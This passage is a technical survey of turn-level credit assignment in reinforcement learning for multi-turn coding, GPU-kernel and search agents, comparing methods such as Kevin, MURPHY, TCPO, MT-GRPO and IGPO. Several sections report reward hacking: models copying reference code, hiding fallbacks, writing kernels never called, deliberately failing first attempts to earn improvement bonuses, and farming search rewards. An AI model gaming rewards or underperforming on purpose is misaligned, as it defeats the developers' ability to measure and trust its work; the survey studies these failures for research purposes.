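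Baronio and colleagues trained a model with each combination of sum or maximum and a discount of 0.4 or 0.8, then evaluated it on 16 episodes of eight turns per task. The sum with a discount of 0.4 gained most from additional turns and ended up best, although its first kernels were slower and less often correct. With fewer turns, the maximum with 0.8 did better. They had expected the maximum to do better overall because users only want the fastest kernel. They tested only two discounts because they lacked the compute for more.

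### The debugging example

Suppose a program in the debugging example scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0.4. A's third program earns 1, its second 0.4 and its first 0.16. The table also shows what happens if the score is the share of tests passed:

| Turn | Return, all tests or nothing | Advantage | Return, partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 | 0.16 | −0.29 | 0.32 | −0.66 |
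| A, turn 2 | 0.4 | +0.35 | 0.8 | +0.51 |
| A, turn 3 | 1 | +1.95 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B, turn 1 | 0 | −0.72 | 0.936 | +0.84 |
| B, turn 2 | 0 | −0.72 | 0.84 | +0.61 |
| B, turn 3 | 0 | −0.72 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| C, each turn | 0 | −0.72 | 0 | −1.44 |
| D, turn 1 | 0.4 | +0.35 | 1 | +1.00 |
| D, turn 2 | 1 | +1.95 | 1 | +1.00 |

Without partial credit, the results are better than GRPO's in one respect. A's useless opening gets an advantage of −0.29 instead of GRPO's +1, and most of the credit goes to the repair that worked. But the opening that B and D share gets −0.72 in one episode and +0.35 in the other, a total of −0.37, so training discourages it more than A's opening, which failed every test.

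This is partly an effect of the pooled baseline. The average return is 0.27 over all 11 turns but 0.14 over the four first turns, because the discount has shrunk the later successes. Liu and colleagues instead compare each turn with the average for the same position in the other episodes. Under that rule, without dividing by the standard deviation, A's opening gets 0.16 − 0.13 = +0.03. The shared opening gets −0.19 in B and +0.35 in D, so the better program now gets the larger push.

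The pooled baseline is still valid. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also pools all turns, points out that what happens in other episodes doesn't depend on the response being scored. Including the response's own episode in the average adds a correction of roughly one over the number of episodes, or 1/16 for Kevin. The wrong ranking of the openings is therefore mostly noise, which more episodes would average out. Kevin also leaves earlier scores out of a turn's return, which avoids the flaw in GRPO that Mishra and colleagues criticise.

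### Partial credit and repeated scores

With partial credit, B's first turn gets a return of 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.096 = 0.936 and A's gets 0.32, even though only A solves the task. Every turn of B has a positive advantage, including the two that fixed nothing. The sum counts the 0.6 again each time the model submits a program of that quality, so an agent can get a fairly high return by writing a mostly correct program and never improving it.

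Kevin scores incorrect kernels zero, which rules out this problem for them. But the same arithmetic applies to correct kernels, because the episode continues after one is submitted. If a model submits the same correct kernel four times, the first turn's reward is 1.62 times the kernel's score, and the next three turns receive 1.56, 1.4 and 1 times the score. Rewarding an early good kernel that later turns preserve makes some sense, but the copies give the first turn more credit than the kernel alone would earn.

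Ma and colleagues avoid paying twice by rewarding the change in the share of tests passed. Their return, without a discount, is

$$G_k=R+c\,(\Phi_K-\Phi_{k-1}),$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\Phi_k$ the share of tests passed after turn $k$ and $c=0.5$. B's turns now earn 0.3, 0 and 0, and A's earn 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3. The solved episode is clearly ahead again. A's useless opening, on the other hand, earns as much as D's good one, because without a discount it gets full credit for everything that A repaired later.

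They tested this on AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across simulated apps and a set of checks inspects the result. Their full method adds an advantage for the whole episode to each turn's advantage. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.3% with GRPO. When they added the final share of passed checks to the episode's score but gave every turn the same credit, the model completed 65.4%. The improvement therefore came from crediting progress to the turn that made it.

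### How strong the discount should be

With a discount of 0.4, the first turn of a four-turn episode receives only 6.4% of the last kernel's score, compared with 51% at a discount of 0.8. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a later project on kernels for AMD's processors, uses a discount of 0.6 over three turns, and Liu and colleagues use no discount.

The evidence against ignoring later turns altogether is clearer. When Liu and colleagues set the discount to 0, the quality of first-turn kernels dropped substantially. This is surprising, because the first turn was then trained only for the quality of its own kernel. They attribute the drop to the influence of early kernels on every later revision. Another possible reason is that, with a discount above 0, later successes provide a training signal on tasks where nearly all first attempts fail. MONA, discussed later, gives a safety reason for a discount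 of 0.

Ma and colleagues found that even a mild discount can hurt. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 1, which removes the discount, increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in their three model sizes. They attribute this to a "length tax", in which each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns get for later rewards by 5%, whether or not the task needed that turn. In more than 90% of the groups whose episodes all succeeded, the shortest episode had the highest average credit. The models learned to take fewer turns and failed more of the harder tasks. Kevin's episodes all have the same number of turns, so its discount cannot favour shorter episodes, although it does favour speedups that come early.

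The discount would matter more for an agent that has to gather information. In the earlier example of a bug that shows up only in a log file, reading the log is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 at Kevin's discount, which is still more than the 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.264 from guessing twice. But if the agent had three turns and needed two of them to find and read the log, searching would be worth 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144, less than the roughly 0.28 from three guesses.

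### Results against single-turn training

For comparison, Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with ordinary GRPO to write one kernel per task, without feedback. This model's reward stopped rising within 50 steps, while Kevin's kept rising through its 40 steps. They then tested both models on 100 new tasks with a budget of 128 kernels per task, divided into episodes in different ways. The reported speedup is the average over tasks of the fastest correct kernel's speedup, counting a task as 0 if none of its 128 kernels was correct.

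| Episodes × turns | Speedup, Kevin | Speedup, single-turn training | Tasks solved, Kevin | Tasks solved, single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 0.65x | 0.70x | 76% | 73% |
| 32 × 4 | 1.02x | 0.81x | 83% | 79% |
| 16 × 8 | 1.10x | 0.85x | 82% | 82% |

With eight turns, Kevin and the model trained on single turns solve equally many tasks, but Kevin's kernels are faster. The untrained model reached a speedup of 0.53x and solved 56% of tasks. With only one turn, the single-turn model writes faster kernels, though Kevin solves slightly more tasks. Both models improve with more turns, but Kevin improves more.

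The 1.10x figure is for the best of 128 attempts. Averaged across eight-turn episodes, the best kernel reached only 0.40x for Kevin and 0.35x for the single-turn model, counting failed episodes as 0. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the discounted return, because Kevin received test results during training and trained on 64 kernels per task in each step, compared with 16 for the single-turn model.

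Dai and colleagues later got much stronger results with a single reward per episode, a trained critic and up to 150 turns in which the agent could use programming tools freely. They criticise Kevin's fixed loop for filling the context with old kernels and preventing the model from learning its own ways of debugging. Their base model had 230 billion parameters and their training set had 6,000 tasks, so the difference in results is weak evidence about the credit rule. The results do show that an agent can learn to write fast kernels without a separate reward for each turn.

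### Compile rewards and copied code

Many early kernels needed only one small fix to compile but still scored 0. Baronio and colleagues tried to help smaller models by adding rewards for code that compiled or ran. The models over-optimised these steps and produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results, so Kevin does not use these rewards.

Some kernel training still uses intermediate rewards for compiling. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) gives −3 to code that does not compile and between −2 and 0 to code that compiles, depending on the share of tests it passes. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, this penalty works like a reward of 1 for compiling. A correct kernel can earn up to 4 more for speed, so the model still has a strong incentive to go beyond compiling.

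Smaller models also earned the reward without writing a working kernel. A 7-billion-parameter model copied the PyTorch reference, which scored 1.3 because it was correct and ran at 1.0x the reference speed. In other cases, the model wrapped a broken kernel in error-handling code that fell back on PyTorch, or wrote a class that inherited from the reference program.

Normalisation makes the model learn such tricks quickly when the tasks are too hard for it. If one response in a group of 16 earns a reward and the other 15 earn nothing, the rewarded response has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$, however small the reward. Baronio and colleagues switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, which could solve some tasks without tricks, and gave a score of 0 to any code that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or the fallback constructions. Before they introduced these stricter checks, even QwQ-32B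 sometimes rewrote only the trivial operations in a sequence and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch.

A model can easily satisfy rules about a program's text without doing the work. Liu and colleagues found models that wrote a kernel and never called it, so they record which kernels run. Without this check, their training stalled after about 50 steps. Some kernels did run but did very little of the computation. One accounted for 0.014% of the total running time on the GPU, so they added a reward for the share of that time spent in the model's own kernels.

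### Junk output

After longer training, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. This appeared first in the last turn of an episode and then spread to earlier turns until the model collapsed. Baronio and colleagues don't explain this order. The last turn may have degraded first because its context is the longest and the least like the model's original training data.

They did find an early warning in the first words of the model's reasoning. QwQ-32B normally starts with "Okay" and a comma, but after about 40 steps it started to write openings such as "Okay Amigos". The share of unusual openings began to rise about 15 steps before the junk appeared.

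A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed learning and did not prevent the junk. Strictly limiting the size of the gradient and dividing each sample's loss by a constant instead of by its length delayed the junk until step 100. Dividing by length weakens the penalty on every token of a long, bad response. With 64 episodes per task instead of 16, junk appeared earlier, around step 30.

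Later kernel projects traced similar instability to small differences between the software that generates text and the software that computes updates. In Dai and colleagues' first attempt, training collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA code is rare in training data, so many of its tokens have very low probabilities, and tiny rounding errors can change the importance ratio enormously. They stabilised training by first fine-tuning the model on its own successful episodes and pretraining the critic. Liu and colleagues discarded every sample whose average ratio between the two programs' probabilities fell outside 0.999 to 1.001. This stabilised training, but the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch rose substantially only after they also changed the reward and filtered out samples with little effect on running time.

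## Passing credit back from later fixes to earlier attempts (MURPHY)

Kevin credits a failed program with what followed it in a single episode, so a promising program gets little reward if the model happened to get the next repair wrong. MURPHY has the model write several repairs of the same failed program and bases that program's reward on all of them. Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop as an extension of GRPO (*MURPHY*, 2025). The revised paper, *MURPHY* (2025), changes one reward rule and adds harder tests.

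Training on a task goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight programs, and the environment scores each by the share of tests it passes.
2. A program that passes every test is finished. For every other program, a new prompt combines the task, the failed program and its error messages.
3. The model writes eight repairs from each of these prompts, and the environment scores them too.
4. The repairs' rewards pass back to the program they grew from.
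5. GRPO compares programs written from the same prompt, using the adjusted rewards.

### Two rules for passing rewards back

Write $r(v)$ for the score of program $v$ and $C(v)$ for its repairs. The adjusted reward $\tilde r(v)$ of a failed program follows one of two rules:

$$\text{max: }\;\tilde r(v)=\max\Big(r(v),\max_{u\in C(v)}\tilde r(u)\Big),\qquad \text{mean: }\;\tilde r(v)=\frac{r(v)+\gamma\,\operatorname{mean}_{u\in C(v)}\tilde r(u)}{Z(v)}.$$

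With two turns, $Z$ is 2 for a failed first program. A program without repairs keeps its own score.

This example tree starts with the opening programs from the debugging example, plus a program E that passes every test on the first attempt. Each failed program gets two repairs instead of eight. The repairs of the shared opening are B's and D's second programs. The repairs of A's opening are A's second program and a lucky rewrite, invented for this example, that passes every test.

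| First program | Own score | Repairs | Reward, max | Advantage | Reward, mean ($\gamma=1$) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4, 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.35 | −0.43 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 0.6, 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.7 | +0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.37 |
| E | 1 | none | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.30 |

Under the max rule, one lucky rewrite gives A's useless first attempt as much credit as a program that was correct immediately. The mean rule gives the three different amounts of credit. Both rules score the repairs themselves the same way. D's repair gets +1 and B's unchanged program gets −1, because GRPO compares them only with each other.

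The max rule's problem grows with the number of repairs. If each repair of A's opening has a 30% chance of working, at least one of eight will work 94% of the time. If each repair of another opening has a 70% chance, at least one of eight will work more than 99.9% of the time. The two openings therefore earn almost the same average reward, although the second is more than twice as likely to be fixed by a single repair.

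Even so, the max rule did at least as well in the experiments. With three attempts per problem, it beat the mean rule by 10.4 points on HumanEval and 5.3 on MBPP for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was about one point, within the variation between evaluation runs. According to the paper, the mean rule does worse because averaging dilutes rare successes.

### The cost of branching

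Eight first programs and eight repairs of each make up to 72 programs per task, and a third turn could add 512 more. The revised paper therefore tests two ways of pruning the tree before passing rewards back. One keeps the programs that contribute most to the spread of scores within each group. The other keeps whole groups of repairs, choosing those whose scores vary most.

Dropping whole groups worked better than pruning within them. It cut the number of programs in the update from 72 to 40 and lowered scores by less than a point on either benchmark, while pruning within groups lowered them by more than two. Time spent on weight updates fell by 74%, but each training step got only 21% shorter because the model still had to write all the programs before any pruning. However, if all eight repairs of a program succeed, their scores don't vary, so that group is among the first dropped and the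 program loses its credit for leading to them.

Training with three turns brought no clear benefit over training with two. Without pruning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83.9% on HumanEval after three-turn training and 86.6% after two-turn training, and its MBPP scores were almost the same.

### Results by difficulty and model size

The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench. GRPO-MT is GRPO applied to whole multi-turn episodes, µCode is the imitation method described earlier, and ReVeal trains one model to write programs and check them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with up to five:

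| Difficulty, attempts | Untrained | GRPO-MT | µCode | ReVeal | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| Easy, 5 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Medium, 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Medium, 5 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Hard, 1 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Hard, 5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 24.3 |

Much of MURPHY's improvement over the untrained model already appears in the first program, although the paper presents these gains as better self-correction. On medium problems, MURPHY leads the untrained model by 5.8 points with one attempt and 5.9 with five. On hard problems, the lead grows from 3.6 to 5.1. The comparison with GRPO-MT is stronger evidence of better self-correction, since MURPHY's lead on medium problems grows from 3.2 to 7.0.

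Weaker models gained more from MURPHY. With three attempts, OLMo-2 improved on its untrained version by 6.2 points on HumanEval and 10.1 on MBPP. The gains were 6.5 and 8.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.2 and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B reached 45.4% with MURPHY, compared with 43.4% with µCode and 41.1% with GRPO-MT, but MURPHY tied with µCode on the hard problems.

### Whether the budgets matched

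The revised paper describes GRPO-MT as trained with a matched compute budget, but GRPO-MT could generate more programs than MURPHY. It started 72 episodes per task and allowed one repair attempt after each failure, for up to 144 programs. MURPHY generated at most 72, so its better results did not come from sampling more. µCode and ReVeal used their own recommended settings, and ReVeal took about 23 hours to train on the same hardware, compared with 11 for MURPHY.

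A bigger concern is that GRPO-MT was a weak baseline. The workshop paper also reports ordinary single-turn GRPO with only eight samples per task. With three attempts on HumanEval, OLMo-2 scored 46.0% before training, 48.2% after single-turn GRPO and 41.9% after GRPO-MT. For Qwen3-4B, MURPHY beat single-turn GRPO by 1.0 point on HumanEval and 0.5 on MBPP. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which the revised paper drops, OLMo-2 scored 3.4% with MURPHY and 6.3% with single-turn GRPO.

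The experiments also don't isolate the effect of passing rewards back. Unlike GRPO-MT, MURPHY also compares repairs of the same program with each other, and no run keeps the tree while giving each program only its own score.

### Scores and credit

Credit should measure how a turn changed the course of the repair, which a score of the current program does not capture. For example, B's second program scores 0.6 although it fixed nothing. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) converts scores into credit by comparing each turn with three references, without building a full tree.

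The basic reference for turn $k$ is the best earlier score, $m_k=\max_{j<k}r_j$, with $m_1=0$. The turn earns credit in proportion to $\max(0,\,r_k-m_k)$. Each training episode runs for a fixed number of turns even after success, so the method can also give a bonus for leaving a correct program intact and a penalty for breaking it.

Some turns bring no progress but lead to a later fix. For these, TCPO looks at the best score still to come, $u_k=\max_{j>k}r_j$, and subtracts the average $u_k$ of other episodes on the same task whose turn $k$ also brought no progress. In the debugging example, before any weighting, this gives:

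| Turn | Score | Progress | Hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A, turn 2 | 0.4 | +0.4 | – |
| A, turn 3 | 1 | +0.6 | – |
| B, turn 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | – |
| B, turn 2 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| B, turn 3 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| C, turn 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C, turn 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D, turn 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | – |
| D, turn 2 | 1 | +0.4 | – |

The opening that B and D share now gets the same credit in both episodes. But the state term again affects B's useless second turn, which gets +0.6 because B's best score from that turn on is the 0.6 it had already reached, and C never scored that high.

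The remaining reference addresses that error. TCPO returns to the same history, samples $M=8$ alternative responses and gives the original the credit

$$q_0-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m,$$

where $q_0$ is its score and $q_m$ the score of alternative $m$. If the alternatives to B's second program averaged 0.8, it would get −0.2. This estimate replaces the hindsight credit only if the scores differ, since a pass-or-fail test often fails all nine. To save compute, TCPO applies it only to the turns whose text was least probable under the model. A resubmitted program is probably easy to predict, so B's error might well survive.

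Liao and colleagues tested each addition on an 8-billion-parameter model. A problem counted as solved if any turn of any of eight episodes was correct:

| Credit for a turn | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the whole episode | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Its own score | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Change from the best earlier score, with bonus and penalty | 62.2% | 31.5% |
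| The same plus hindsight | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Full TCPO | 65.2% | 32.2% |

The alternatives added only 3% to 5% to training time. When the model also trained on them as extra samples, the scores rose to 69.2% and 34.5%, a larger gain than from using them as a reference for credit. The measure doesn't account for whether the model later breaks a correct answer, so it can't show whether the penalty for doing so works. On AppWorld, a benchmark of errands carried out in apps, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of the standard test tasks with TCPO, compared with 72.6% with GVPO, an earlier turn-level method.

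*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) assigns credit at a finer level than turns, to the first faulty passage within a single program.

### Learning to fail first

If a failed attempt earns credit for a later fix, a model might learn to fail on purpose. The risk depends on the formula, and an early method shows how. In SCoRe, by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, the model answers, is asked to look for mistakes and answers again without outside feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to give its best answer at once and then leave it alone. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ for improving on the first answer. If the first answer is rewarded with weight $w$ and also gets credit for everything that follows, its return is

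$$w\,r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(w-\alpha)\,r_1+(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

When $\alpha$ is larger than $w$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers. SCoRe has $w=1$ and recommends an $\alpha$ above 1, so the model can have an incentive to get its first answer wrong. The bonus did no visible harm on competition mathematics, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without it, and second-answer accuracy was 64.4% with it and 62.6% without. A preliminary training stage had already improved second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. When *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) used this stage, the small models' second programs overlapped so much with their first that constraining the first also held back the second, and training became unstable.

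*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, provides direct evidence of deliberate failure. With no separate reward for the first program, the model repeated it unchanged in 46.9% of cases. Adding an improvement bonus of only 0.1 led the model to write extremely poor first programs on purpose. This fits the formula, since the first program's reward had a weight of zero, which any bonus exceeds.

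*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) avoids the problem by also rewarding a correct first answer. The model answers, argues against its own answer and then decides on a final one. A correct final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, and a correct verdict on the objection adds 0.4. Correcting a wrong first answer in this way therefore earns at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Getting the first answer right and keeping it earns the same amount, 1 + 1 + 0.4.

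MURPHY's current rules never reward a failed program more than a correct one either. Under the max rule a failed program can at best tie with a correct one, and under the mean rule it always receives less. The workshop paper's mean rule did not divide by $Z$, however, so with $\gamma=1$ a program that passed 0.6 of the tests and whose repairs averaged 0.8 would have received 1.4, more than the 1 for a correct program. In the published runs with the max rule, first-attempt scores on HumanEval rose for all three models, so there is no sign that they learned to fail on the first attempt.

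Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, give the two turns different credit. Their model writes a program in the drawing language TikZ to reproduce an image, sees the result and revises the program. The first program gets the revision's score $r_2$, and the revision gets the improvement $r_2-r_1$, where $r_1$ is the first program's score. If the first program also got only the improvement, training could favor worse first programs, because one that scored 0 would earn more than one that scored 0.6 when both revisions scored 1. Subtracting $r_1$ from the revision's credit doesn't cause this problem, because the first program is already fixed and $r_1$ acts as a baseline.

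After this training, 92.7% of the model's first programs produced a valid image, compared with 88.3% after the same number of extra iterations of single-turn GRPO. But the two-turn method made 16 weight updates per iteration, while the single-turn setup made one, so the gap may not be due entirely to the credit rule. Revision helped mainly when the first image was poor, improving 76% of the least accurate images but only 23% of the most accurate.

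Tian and colleagues also tried the other combinations. When the first program got only its own score, revisions brought almost no improvement at step 50, and training collapsed around step 82. When the revision got the full final score, training collapsed by step 26, with programs reaching the length limit. Subtracting $r_1$ shouldn't change the expected gradient for the revision, so the difference probably comes from noise. The researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

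## Rewards for intermediate tool calls in search agents (MT-GRPO)

Tests can score the program a debugging agent writes in each turn, but a search agent has no answer to score until its last turn, so rewards for its earlier turns must be based on something else. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote such rewards by hand in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the agent may search Wikipedia once in turn 1 and must answer a trivia question in turn 2. A later revision, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2026), covers longer episodes and PPO.

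The main rewards in the two-turn task are:

| Reward | Turn | Maximum | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | 1 | 0.2 | The search call is valid and runs |
| Search answer | 1 | 0.5 | The retrieved text contains an accepted answer |
| Exact match | 2 | 1 | The final answer matches an accepted answer |
| Format | 2 | 0.2 | The output has the required tags in the right places |

### Separate advantages for the search and the answer

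MT-GRPO, short for multi-turn GRPO, adds up the search rewards and the answer rewards separately. It then normalises each sum over the group of attempts, as GRPO does. This gives a turn advantage $\hat A_i^T$ and an outcome advantage $\hat A_i^O$ for episode $i$, which it combines as

$$\hat A_{i,1}=\hat A_i^T+\lambda\hat A_i^O,\qquad \hat A_{i,2}=\hat A_i^O.$$

The search turn gets credit for the outcome, weighted by $\lambda$, because the query affects the answer. The answer turn gets no credit for the search because it can't affect a search that has already finished.

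Suppose the model makes four attempts at one question. Leaving out the format reward and setting $\lambda=1$, three ways of using the rewards give these advantages:

| Episode | Search reward | Answer reward | Outcome only, both turns | Summed rewards, both turns | MT-GRPO, turn 1 | MT-GRPO, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: finds the answer, answers correctly | 0.7 | 1 | +1 | +1.47 | +1.97 | +1 |
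| X: finds the answer, answers wrongly | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.03 | −1 |
| Y: finds nothing useful, answers wrongly | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −1.29 | −1.65 | −1 |
| Z: broken search call, correct from memory | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.18 | −0.30 | +1 |

With the outcome reward alone, Z's broken call gets the same +1 as W's successful search, so a model that often answers correctly from memory can unlearn searching. Summing the rewards fixes this, but the score for the answer in the second turn then also includes the search. As a result, X's wrong answer gets only −0.37 and Z's correct answer only +0.18, while MT-GRPO scores them −1 and +1.

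### Results against outcome-only training

Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 21 attempts per question. The table shows each validation reward as a share of its maximum:

| Model | Tool execution | Search answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 28% | 19% | 4.7% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
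| GRPO, summed rewards | 100% | 74% | 33.5% |
| MT-GRPO | 100% | 79% | 50.1% |

The model trained on outcomes alone gradually stopped searching, but that cannot fully explain its accuracy of zero, since models can answer many of these questions from memory. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model prompted to reason without search scored 45.6 on TriviaQA, though on a more lenient measure of word overlap. The outcome-only model also earned only a fifth of the format reward, so its output had probably broken down altogether. The first version of the MT-GRPO paper gives the baselines 20% to 30% accuracy in its conclusion, which doesn't match its table.

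The comparison with summed rewards is more informative, because that model was trained with the same rewards and also learned to search. MT-GRPO scored only 4 percentage points higher than that model on retrieval, but almost 17 points higher on accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the answer turn, which fits the example above.

Across ten runs of each method, results varied less with MT-GRPO than with either alternative. However, tool use with MT-GRPO dropped sharply around steps 230 to 250 before recovering.

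### More than two turns, and PPO

The first version's formula only covers one search followed by one answer. The revision extends it to $K$ turns:

$$\hat A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}\hat A^I_{i,l}+\alpha^{K-k}\hat A^O_i.$$

Here $\hat A^I_{i,l}$ compares the reward in turn $l$ with the rewards of other responses from the same state, and $\alpha$ discounts later turns. Sampling $G$ responses in every state before the last turn requires $G^{K-1}$ episodes. With 21 responses per state, a two-turn task needs 21 episodes and a four-turn task needs 9,261. All episodes in a group must also have the same number of turns, although some questions need one search and others need several.

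The PPO version, MT-PPO, avoids both problems because a critic supplies the baseline. It places each reward at the end of its turn and uses GAE with $\gamma=\lambda=1$. The advantage at the start of a turn is then the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards minus the critic's prediction, as in RLEF. Unlike RLEF's critic, MT-PPO's critic also makes predictions within turns.

For search, another language model that knows the correct answer judges each turn. It gives +0.1 for the correct format or −0.2 for a wrong one, +0.3 for useful retrieved text, and −0.1 for every search made so far. Wei and colleagues report that MT-PPO had the highest answer accuracy of the methods they compared. In Sokoban, it solved 65.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 50.8% for PPO with all rewards summed at the end and 38.3% for PPO with only the outcome reward.

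With a perfect critic, moving a reward from the end of the episode to its own turn would make no difference. The critic's input includes the earlier turns, so its prediction would include their rewards, and subtracting that prediction from the return would remove them. Immediate rewards help because they leave a real, imperfect critic with less to learn. The search experiments don't isolate this effect, because the version with summed rewards also used a different set of rewards.

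### Collecting rewards without finishing the task

An agent with intermediate rewards may learn to collect them without completing the task. Kevin's developers saw this when they rewarded code for compiling. The damage is limited in the two-turn search task because the agent can earn the search rewards only once. If an agent could make ten searches and got 0.2 for each valid one, five pointless searches would earn as much as a correct answer.

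MT-PPO's search penalty reduces this incentive. A correctly formatted but useless search earns 0 the first time, −0.1 the second and −0.2 the third. A useful search earns 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. But the judge's instructions don't require the useful text to be new, so an agent could earn 0.6 instead of 0.3 by making the same successful search three times. Wei and colleagues found that without the penalty, the number of searches became excessive or erratic and training became less stable. Tripling the penalty, which makes even a useful second search earn −0.2, lowered accuracy.

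Retrieval rewards are also easier to earn if one call can contain several queries. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which compares ways of rewarding search agents, therefore runs only the first query in each call.

Intermediate rewards can also favour the wrong action without any obvious cheating. Suppose one query returns a long list that contains the accepted answer, and the model answers correctly from it 40% of the time. Another returns a clear explanation that never states the answer in the accepted wording but leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. If the rewards are added, the first query earns 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1 on average and the second earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so training would favour the first query even though it leads to fewer correct answers.

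### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published a rule in 1999 for adding rewards without changing which policy is best. It starts with a potential $\Phi(S)$, a number that says how promising a state is. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

$$F_k=\gamma\,\Phi(S_{k+1})-\Phi(S_k),\qquad \Phi(\text{final state})=0.$$

Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel:

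$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,k-1}F_k=-\Phi(S_1).$$

The total added reward depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every attempt at a task. The added rewards therefore shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank. An agent that reaches a promising state and then fails loses that added reward at the end.

In the debugging example, the potential could be the share of tests that the current program passes. Without a discount, the outcome reward $R$ plus all the added rewards from turn $k$ onwards comes to $R-\Phi(S_k)$:

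| Episode | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | – |

The potential acts as a baseline here, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Shaping also doesn't change the credit for the good opening that B and D share, which still gets 0 in B and 1 in D. If each turn received only its own added reward, the opening would get 0.6 in both episodes. Apart from the outcome reward in the last turn, this is GAE at $\lambda=0$ with $\Phi$ in place of the critic. The credit is then only as good as the potential, and the guarantee no longer applies.

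None of the hand-written search rewards satisfies the rule. The agent keeps the 0.2 for a valid call and the 0.5 for finding the answer even if it answers wrongly. The search-answer reward would satisfy the rule if the agent earned the 0.5 only when the answer first appeared and lost it at the end. The search penalty is meant to change the objective, because it makes a correct answer after one search worth more than the same answer after four.

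*TIPS* builds its turn rewards on potential-based shaping. The potential comes from the likelihood of the correct answer under a teacher model. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score by 11.8% relative to PPO.

### Information gain (IGPO)

Checking retrieved text for the answer misses partial progress. If the question asks where a film's director was born, the first search may find only the director's name, which is necessary but earns nothing under the search-answer reward. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much each turn raises the model's probability of the correct answer. For a correct answer $y^*$ of $L$ tokens, let

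$$\ell(S)=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_j\mid S,y^*_{<j}),\qquad r_k=\ell(S_{k+1})-\ell(S_k).$$

The first quantity is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, and the reward $r_k$ is its increase during turn $k$. The software appends the correct answer to the text and computes its probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. It can do this for all turns in a single pass, which adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

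The method, information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO), normalises the information gains and the outcome rewards separately within each group. Each turn then receives the sum of its own normalised reward and all later ones. A group can therefore provide a training signal even when every attempt gives a wrong answer.

The experiments used Google search with up to ten turns. The scores are the average word overlap with the correct answer on seven datasets:

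| Training reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
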